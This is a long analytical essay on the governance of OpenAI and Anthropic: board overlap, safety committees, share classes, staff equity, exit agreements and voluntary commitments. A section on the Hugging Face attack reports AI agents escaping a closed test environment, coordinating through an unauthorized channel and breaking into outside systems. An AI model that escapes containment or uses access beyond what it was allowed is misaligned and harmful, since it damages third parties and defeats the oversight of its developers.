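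Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. The length of the delays also matters, because a two-month delay might lose the company customers, while a two-day delay would barely affect it. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee or that it has asked for little.

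Even so, the delays count against the most sweeping criticisms. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had imposed its values on the business. Its directors tried to do that in November 2023 and failed, but Kolter has since described two apparent successes. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that the leading AI companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest" whatever their legal structure. That may be true of the largest decisions, but a company that always put its financial interest first wouldn't have accepted the delays.

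A better-supported worry is that the committee has too little help. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to assist them. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition thinks his answer ignores the settlement. Taylor was asked about staff rather than legal powers, but his answer suggests that the committee relies on the company it supervises for expertise.

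The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the first year, says it does. If the committee is short of staff, the first thing to find out is whether the Foundation has asked the company for any.

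### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's board could insist on more staff, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, to both boards. Quartz (2026) linked the appointments to the planned IPO. The OpenAI Foundation said the two men combined ambitious innovation with "disciplined governance" and had experience in philanthropy. Not For Private Gain notes that their companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

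That left Kolter as the only director who sat only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's other nine directors sit on both boards.

*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the settlement's deadline with about six weeks to spare, but the two states' wording differs slightly. Delaware required at least two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, which OpenAI now has. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter to serve only there. If "current" meant already on the board in October 2025, a director who joined later doesn't qualify. But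 the clause more naturally reads as a way to create some distance between the boards, so California probably cares more about the number of separate directors than about when they joined.

Kolter and Christiano give the Foundation's board little independence from the company. A majority of that board is six, so they would need four colleagues to join them in overruling a company board on which those colleagues also sit. Shared membership does give the Foundation's directors detailed knowledge of the business, and before 2025 there was only one board. But most directors now have a second duty, to a company with ordinary shareholders. OpenAI must train them every year on how to handle the two roles, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide that training. When the news site CalMatters asked what other safeguards would keep the Foundation independent, OpenAI did not respond,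 according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Christiano is hard to describe as a company loyalist. He owns no OpenAI shares, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Some readers replied that working with OpenAI had compromised safety researchers before, and one asked whether the committee would act as a check in practice. Christiano advised judging OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far made little of its work verifiable.

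Other directors have financial ties to companies that deal with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists three cases and calls them "self-dealing":

- **Cerebras**, a chip maker, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in it.
- **Helion**, a nuclear fusion company, has been in talks to sell OpenAI power. Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion.
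- **Sierra**, a software company, is an OpenAI business partner. Taylor is its chief executive.

These are conflicts of interest if the details are right. Self-dealing is a more serious charge that depends on whether the people with stakes took part in the decisions and whether OpenAI paid a fair price. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflicts policy, so outsiders can't check. Its 2019 rule wouldn't have covered these cases, because it concerned stakes in OpenAI itself.

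The settlement requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but it lets OpenAI Group's board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets the requirement if only employment counts as such a relationship. According to Not For Private Gain, most of the other directors are too entangled with OpenAI's business to qualify under a strict reading.

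### The Hugging Face attack and the investigations

The hardest test of the settlement's first year came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment during evaluations of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and other accounts, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel, and around 700 joined the attack.

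OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot". It said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. In August, it slowed some training and promised new safeguards. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organizations' systems during testing, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

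The coalition rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. A breach would be hard to prove on the public evidence, because the memorandum applies that rule to OpenAI Group's board and the committee, and nobody outside the company knows whether either heard about the June warning. If neither did, the more obvious problem is the committee's oversight, which covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models were still in testing.

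To show mission drift rather than just careless testing, an investigator would need evidence that commercial hurry explained the decision to resume on 7 July. State officials can demand internal documents that campaigners can't. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that California opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena. By then OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

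Bonta's public statement was about whether developers are legally responsible for cyberattacks by their models, and he didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the settlement. But the subpoenas show one advantage of keeping a nonprofit parent, which is that the officials who negotiated its conditions still have authority over it.

### Questions before the IPO

OpenAI will be the first American charity to list a company it controls, according to Aguilar and Bracy. Their coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose what nonprofit control could cost investors. This request seems slightly at odds with the complaint that the nonprofit has too little control. The two are consistent if the nonprofit has strong powers that it rarely uses, since a future board could use them more often.

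Several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it took their concerns seriously and would respond "constructively". According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a House committee is investigating the business dealings of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine them.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. Under the settlement, the company can't weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's written approval. But nine of the 11 people who would decide whether to give that approval are also directors of the company. California would have 21 days to study a major change and, if it objected, would probably have to go to court.

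Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the settlement should its structure lower its share price. Anthropic's successful listing makes such a request harder to justify, since Anthropic's investors also have limited power over its board. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic's investors at least have an override, while OpenAI's would not.

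## Anthropic's trust, founders and public shareholders

Anthropic's override is hard to judge by itself because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the seven founders, the staff and the public shareholders each hold some power over the company. The trust elects most of the directors. It began as a committee that Anthropic wrote into the documents of a 2021 funding round and took its present form in 2023.

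### How the Trust works

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to hold property for particular people. In an ordinary trust, those people can sue if the trustees neglect them. The aim of Anthropic's trust is the same as the company's. According to Anthropic, the trustees must make sure that the company "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The trustees therefore can't consider only the mission, whereas OpenAI's directors must do so on questions of safety.

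The Trust has five seats, and the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic picked the original five. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive before adding anyone. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

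A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue careless trustees, so Delaware lets the trust agreement name someone else who can. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers when it designed the Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the agreement names the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These shareholders could therefore sue if they thought the trustees were ignoring their interests, but members of the public could not. The shareholders would presumably have to show that the trustees had broken the Trust's terms, which would be difficult if the trustees had weighed both the shareholders' interests and the public's.

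Anthropic phased in the Trust's power over the board. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise over time or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, by September 2027. It argued that a young company works best when it has few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more once it has large effects on others.

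The Trust got its majority early but soon lost it. On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up most of the board. About a month later, another Trust appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October, which left the Trust with three of the six sitting directors. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston has said that the Trust "kinda" elects a majority of the board.

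### Five classes of shares

The company's listing added founders' and employees' votes to this arrangement. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed the day before it priced its shares, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
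| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, which has one share | Elects and removes most directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, which has one share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

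A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders in proportion, which would leave the decision to investors.

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote. The company's offering closed on 20 November, with the banks taking up their option on another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). That brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price, without changing the founders' share of the vote.

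The board has seven seats. The Trust alone elects three directors, and in October its appointees were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Shareholders elect another three, so the founders can now fill those seats whenever they agree. Before the listing, Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held them.

The Trust also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie. Ortutay reports that the Trust can't appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. But if the committee refuses, the employees vote on the decision, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The Trust also doesn't need the committee's consent to remove the director for misconduct.

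### A costly delay, step by step

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn several billion dollars in its first three months. The trustees want to delay its release by three months for more safety tests, and the founders want to release it now.

Management makes the first decision, and the trustees can only advise. Anthropic's prospectus states that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They might not hear about the release in time to advise on it. The Trust gets advance notice of certain actions, and the examples in loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. Selling access to a new model is neither of these. The trustees could ask for the test results, but they would first have to know about the release.

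The dispute then goes to the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust chose both of them, and they would probably examine the evidence first. The trustees can't tell them how to vote, though, because directors owe their duties to the company. If all three of the Trust's directors support the delay and the other three oppose it, the vote is tied. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei could release the model.

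The trustees would next try to fill the empty seat with someone who favors the delay. If it is the seventh seat, the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can reject that person. The employees would then decide, and they might side with the founders, or with the trustees if the test results were alarming enough. If a sitting director holds the seventh seat, the trustees can fill the vacancy themselves. They would still need all four of their directors to vote for the delay, and they could freely replace only three.

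If the trustees win, four directors can order the delay and even dismiss Amodei. The founders couldn't undo this with their 50.1%, because the Class F share carries no vote on the Trust's directors. But they could leave, and much of the staff might go with them, as nearly happened at OpenAI in 2023. The trustees might also need weeks to find a director and get through an employee vote, while a company can release a model in a day.

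If the founders instead want the delay and investors object, public shareholders can't elect a director or pass a resolution against the founders' votes. A lawsuit would probably fail, so most of them could only sell their shares. The structure therefore protects cautious managers from investors much better than it restrains managers who are in a hurry.

### Whether investors can still remove the Trust

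Anthropic's 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and shareholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of this investor override.

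Anthropic and its lawyers said that the majority required for an override would rise as the Trust gained power, but neither gave a percentage. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 doesn't contain the override either. It allows Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agree. As loops concludes, any override would have had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published by early October.

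Reports on the listing don't establish whether the investor override survived it. KSL reports that the prospectus provides for the possibility that Class T stock "goes away", to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There therefore still seems to be a way to end the Trust's power, but KSL doesn't identify who can use it or what majority they would need. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This differs from an investor override because the public shareholders have no part in it.

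If the override did survive, its effect depends heavily on whether the Class F share counts toward the majority. Suppose it does. Investors could then never remove the Trust alone, because they hold only 49.9% of the votes. The founders would need some investors' help, and the amount follows from simple arithmetic:

share of the other votes needed = (majority required − 50.1%) ÷ 49.9%

The majorities in this table are examples, not Anthropic's actual terms.

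| Majority required | Share of the other votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% |

The founders could meet a two-thirds rule by winning a third of the votes they don't hold. This would undermine Fried's argument, made before Anthropic published its plan for the founders' share, that the threat of removal by investors keeps guardians reasonable. The trustees would instead have to worry about the founders, the people they are most likely to confront over a rushed release.

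If the Class F share doesn't count, investors keep the power Fried had in mind. The trustees would then face pressure from the founders, who could resist them on the board, and from investors, who could threaten to abolish the Trust.

### The trustees and their record

The first five trustees came mostly from AI policy and evidence-focused charities. They were Jason Matheny, who headed the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl, of the antipoverty group Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

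Of the original trustees, only Shah, who chairs the Trust, remains. Matheny and Christiano left within the first year. Richard Fontaine, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, joined later, and Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. In January 2026 Bahl and Robinson left, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, has joined since. The newest trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, was appointed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). By the end of that month Cuéllar was no longer a trustee, and his successor had not been chosen.

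The trustees have become more eminent and less specialized. None of the four serving at the end of October was known mainly for AI safety research, although Anthropic still lists that field first among their areas of expertise. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This mix of backgrounds might be enough for choosing directors, since Bernanke has plenty of experience judging people who run large institutions. But it is a weakness if the trustees have to decide whether a worrying test result justifies a delay that Anthropic's own researchers consider unnecessary.

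The Trust's known actions are nearly all appointments. It has chosen new trustees and put Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and apparently Liddell on the board. Anthropic's announcement about Liddell didn't say who had appointed him, so loops inferred it by elimination. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The Trust may have done so privately, but the public record contains no example comparable to the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested.

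Some critics think the Trust is powerless. They argue that shareholders can apparently abolish it, that its agreement is secret, and that Anthropic has never shown that the trustees could do something shareholders opposed. They also note that the Trust was slow to replace trustees who left. It was slow again in 2026, when it left Kreps's seat empty for at least five months and so lacked the majority that Anthropic had just announced. According to loops, a private voting agreement could also limit whom the Trust may appoint.

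The Trust has some power, since it holds three of the seven board seats and its directors run the committee that deals with safety. But Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, is probably right that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. He told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with their directors have to go to the trouble of removing them, and may not be able to remove a majority.

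In 2023 Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Its lawyers called it "a kind of modest experiment" and defended the shareholders' override by arguing that nobody gets such a novel structure right at the first attempt. This is a reasonable argument for letting the Trust be amended, but an experiment also needs results that people can examine. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic published how often the trustees had asked for information, how often it had refused, and whether any of their advice had changed a decision.

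### Founder control as a safeguard and a risk

The founders' majority was added to Anthropic's original design. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the company's leaders had never had extra voting power before, and the change is meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change before the listing.

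This arrangement has advantages as a safeguard. No bidder can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market, and the founders would keep their majority even if the share price fell. They also have a better claim than most executives to be trusted with the mission, because they left OpenAI to pursue it. The arrangement may also be more stable than OpenAI's was in 2023, because it gives formal power to the people the staff would probably follow anyway.

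The founders and the Trust can also block each other. The founders would normally have enough votes to end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, but the board has to propose the change first. If the Trust had all four of its seats and its directors usually voted together, the founders would need at least one of those directors to support the proposal. Elon Musk faced no such obstacle when xAI gave up the same status.

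The risk is that the founders drift. They own large stakes, even if they have pledged to give most of their wealth away, so they may be among the last to notice if Anthropic no longer needs to stay at the frontier to make AI safe. Public shareholders can't correct them, and the Trust can do so only with the support of its own directors and, for the seventh seat, perhaps of the employees too. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they like as long as they hold the Class F share. He seems right about decisions the founders agree on, given how a dispute over a delayed model would probably go.

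### When the founders leave

If founders leave, control could become concentrated in fewer people before it ends. Only the remaining founders decide how to vote the Class F share, so if three of the seven left and the share was still in force, three of the other four could cast 50.1% of the votes.

Once most of the founders have left and the share has ended, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Ordinary shareholders will then control the elections that the founders control now, but only about a third of the board will be up for election each year. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. That is an advantage for Anthropic, because an investor who wanted quick changes would have to win elections over several years and would still face the Trust's directors.

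The Trust should gain the most from the founders' departure. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point, and its directors would no longer share the board with three chosen by the founders. But the Trust could also lose protection. If an investor override exists and the founders' votes count toward it, investors now need the founders' support to use it. They would no longer need that support after the Class F share ends, so pension funds, index funds and other large shareholders might together be able to abolish the Trust, which by then would be the main check on the company.

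Anthropic has also planned for losing the Trust. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". The directors would then have only the loose balancing duty that applies at any public benefit corporation.

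## Hiring, staff ownership and internal culture

Staff can settle a dispute over who controls a lab. OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Anthropic's employees may one day vote on who fills the deciding seat on its board. What employees want depends partly on whom the lab hires, what they learn there and how it pays them.

### Bankers and social workers in Bolivia

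When commercial microfinance began, nobody had quite the right experience, because a loan officer had to judge credit like a banker and work with very poor customers like a social worker. SSIR's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes radical social workers working in a bank and bankers holding meetings in a crowded market, which neither group had ever expected to do.

*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared how two Bolivian lenders hired staff to balance a social mission with financial goals. Banco Solidario hired people with experience in either social work or finance. Caja Los Andes hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them to care about both the mission and the finances.

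*Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) reports that former social workers at Banco Solidario stressed lending to poor entrepreneurs while former bankers stressed profit, and that the disagreement turned into personal conflict. Los Andes made the same employees responsible for both aims and rewarded them for working toward both. It developed a shared culture and kept pursuing both aims.

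Battilana and Dorado concluded that a new kind of hybrid organization needs a common identity, and that hiring and training are crucial early ways to create one. They also found that these methods can only partly reduce the tension between the organization's aims.

A comparison of two lenders can show how hiring might cause or prevent conflict, but not how often it does. Los Andes opened in 1995, three years after Banco Solidario, so it could learn from the older bank's mistakes, and its managers may have been better. Its loans also served both aims at once, which made it easier to train one person to pursue both. A shared staff identity could also be a disadvantage, since there may be nobody left to object if the whole organization drifts.

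Almandoz, a management scholar, found something similar among groups trying to open community banks. According to IESE Insight, groups with more founders from finance were less likely to succeed, apparently because those founders were less committed and tended to leave for more profitable opportunities. Founders aren't ordinary employees, but the finding suggests that people bring their old motives to a new organization.

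### Negotiation in French work-integration enterprises

A work-integration enterprise hires people who have been unemployed for a long time, sells what they produce and prepares them for ordinary jobs. In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) used data that tracked the same French work-integration enterprises from 2003 to 2007. They studied the effects of social imprinting, their term for a founding team's strong early emphasis on the social mission.

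Social imprinting had two opposite effects. It improved social results directly, but it also lowered productivity, and less productive enterprises had worse social results:

total effect on social results = direct gain − loss through lower productivity

Suppose a strong founding purpose helps an enterprise find jobs for ten more people a year, but lower sales mean it takes on fewer trainees, so four fewer find work. The enterprise still finds jobs for six more people overall, but it could have helped more by protecting its sales.

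The data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. For example, founders who care most about the mission may hire people who are harder to train, which would also lower productivity.

In these enterprises, staff often disagreed about how trainees should spend their time. Production work brings in revenue and teaches a trade, while time with a social worker might solve a housing problem or produce a decent CV. Trainees need both kinds of help to find and keep a job, so both sides had a point. Some social workers and commercial staff opposed each other so strongly that they risked paralyzing the enterprise.

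Battilana and her co-authors then compared individual enterprises to see how some coped. One effective approach was to give social work and production to separate groups and bring them together in "spaces of negotiation", where they discussed each trade-off until they agreed. This evidence comes from case studies, so it is weaker than the panel results, but it suggests that an organization can employ specialists with different loyalties, as Banco Solidario did, if it gives them a regular way to settle their differences.

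### Hiring at the labs

AI labs can't easily copy Los Andes. They need engineers with rare experience, and many of those engineers come from large companies such as Google and Meta. Fast growth also makes it harder to train people in a common culture. If a lab doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees are new, and they may learn its habits mostly from each other.

Managers can help idealists work with colleagues who care mainly about business. Battilana describes an American natural foods retailer that employed both groups. Managers who valued both the ideals and the business helped the two groups get along, and the company favored those managers for promotion. A large European cooperative bank trained its senior managers for several years and promoted them partly for their commitment to its values. A candidate there had seen "many brilliant people fail" because they lacked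 that commitment. A lab could do the same, but a test of values can turn into a test of loyalty, and the lab would then lose the people most likely to notice drift.

The French approach would suit a lab better, because safety research and sales are already separate jobs. Safety researchers and product managers could meet before each release and agree on how much testing it needs. This would work only if the researchers could insist on more testing, because if managers can launch the product whenever the talks fail, the researchers are only giving advice.

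### Exit agreements at OpenAI

Labs pay staff partly in equity, which employees earn, or "vest", in stages over several years. They normally keep vested equity when they leave, but in a private company they can usually sell it only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. Waiting for the next sale gives employees a reason to stay and keep quiet, but someone who has already sold enough can afford to resign.

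Until 2024, OpenAI used vested equity to discourage criticism from people who left. Its exit papers barred them from ever criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. According to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, acknowledging that the agreement existed also violated it. Business Insider reported that the wording had been standard since 2019, the year OpenAI created the for-profit arm in which staff could hold a stake.

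Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had threatened the vested equity of former employees who did not sign NDAs. The report came shortly after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a safety team. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he’s embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) reported that the company would stop making the threat.

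Days later Vox obtained documents signed by Altman and other executives. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that Altman had known. He may have signed them without reading closely, but he had good reason to read them because they gave the company broad power over its employees' wealth. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

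OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is only a partial defense, because a threat can silence people even if no one acts on it. Former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders why a lab changed course, so these agreements made drift at OpenAI harder to detect for about five years.

At least one departing employee refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI policy and forecasting, left in April 2024 expecting to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. He kept it after OpenAI changed its policy.

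### The former employees' court filing

On 11 April 2025, the law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief from Kokotajlo and 11 other former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's plan to end the nonprofit's control. Most of the 12 had worked on AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

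Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quoted former OpenAI employees' argument that a restructuring that removed the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission". MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) reported that they also argued it would break faith with employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments. If they were right, staff who chose to work at OpenAI because of its promises had given it something like a donation.

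One of the 12, Todor Markov, went further in a separate declaration. He called OpenAI's charter, in which it promised to put safety and broad benefit first, a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic people. That would be hypocrisy from the start rather than mission drift. Markov based this partly on the exit agreements. He believed Altman had lied about them and was therefore probably lying about the charter too. The inference is weak, because a leader can be dishonest about one embarrassing policy and sincere about the organization's purpose.

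Markov told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. But he had also joined Anthropic, a rival, so his financial interests were mixed. OpenAI pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic and said, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere". This didn't answer the group's main objection, that the nonprofit would lose control.

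The judge refused the former employees' brief. She explained in her order, quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage. She did not rule on whether the former employees were right.

Less than two weeks after the filing, former employees and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the Not For Private Gain letter, which they also sent to the nonprofit's board, Fortune reported. OpenAI dropped the plan in May after talks with the two attorneys general. The former employees may have influenced the officials, but they had no power to stop the plan themselves.

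### Whether staff who own shares will choose growth

One argument is that staff with valuable shares will side with growth, because the shares may be most of what they own and a long delay for safety could lower their price. Staff can also affect what the lab does, since it can't operate without them.

Owning shares should give an employee acting alone little reason not to object. If an engineer owns $5 million of shares and her objection has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a delay that would cut their value by 20%, the expected loss on her shares is about $100. She probably has more to fear from losing a promotion or the equity she hasn't yet earned.

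The incentive is much stronger when staff act together, because together they can change the outcome. The revolt of November 2023 fits this explanation, since a large share sale was at stake. But many of the staff may have been loyal to Altman or afraid that the company would collapse, so their letter can't show how much the money mattered.

Kokotajlo and Markov show that equity does not always decide what people do, as do Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start a new company. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before it listed, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to ABC News, Dario Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, so a resignation can at least make a lab's leaders respond in public.

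But these people are a small minority of the labs' staff, and most of them protested by leaving or after they had left. Each resignation can make the next internal argument harder to win, because the employees who remain tend to be more comfortable with the lab's direction. A lab that wants its staff to act as a safeguard has to make it safe for them to dissent and stay.

### Anthropic's donation pledges

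Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had committed to match. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. That stake would be worth $65 billion to $88 billion, depending on which report of the company's first-day value is right.

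How much a pledge weakens the pull of money depends on how much the donor cares about the recipients. Suppose releasing a model early would add $10 billion to a founder's stake. The founder would keep $2 billion and charity would get $8 billion. Let *w* be how much the founder values a dollar for charity compared with a dollar of their own. Then:

share of the original financial incentive that remains = 0.2 + 0.8*w*

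| Value of a charity's dollar to the founder (*w*) | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 140% |

*w* could easily be above 1 for a founder who already has billions. Another billion would barely change the founder's life, but it could pay for a lot of medicine or safety research. The pledge would then give a generous founder a stronger and more respectable reason to want a high share price. Matching has a similar effect on employees, since a higher price may increase the value of both their own gift and the company's match.

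The pledges are still some evidence of good motives. A founder who gives out of concern for other people should also consider the harm a rushed model might do to those people, which a founder who wants only to be rich would ignore. But even a founder who cares about others could misjudge that risk, because large, definite donations are easier to picture than a small chance of disaster. The pledges probably do more to change where the money goes than to reduce founders' desire to make it.

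Gifts of Anthropic stock could also create new dependence outside the company. AI safety charities may come to rely on them, and their researchers are among the people best able to recognize drift at the company. If the charities sold the shares at once, they would have less reason to care about the price, but they would still need the donors' goodwill for the next gift.

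## Promises that no outsider can enforce

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no one outside the lab can enforce. AI labs have promised not to work on weapons, to help a rival that is about to succeed, and to stop training models they can't make safe. Staff, donors and customers have relied on such promises, partly because the law gives a lab's directors so much discretion.

### What makes a promise credible

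Outsiders have more reason to believe a specific promise, such as to wait 14 days, than a promise to act responsibly, because they know what to check. Someone also has to be able to check, since most of a lab's work is hidden. And the lab has to lose something if it breaks the promise, such as customers or researchers.

A lab that cared only about money would keep a promise when:

gain from breaking it < chance of being caught × loss if caught

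Suppose breaking a promise would earn a lab $2 billion, and being caught would cost it $5 billion. Keeping the promise makes financial sense only if the chance of being caught is above 40%.

If a lab can rewrite a promise before acting against it, there is no breach to catch, and the lab gives up only the trust it loses by rewriting. A credible promise therefore also needs a rule that makes changes public, slow or dependent on someone else's consent.

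### DeepMind's terms with Google

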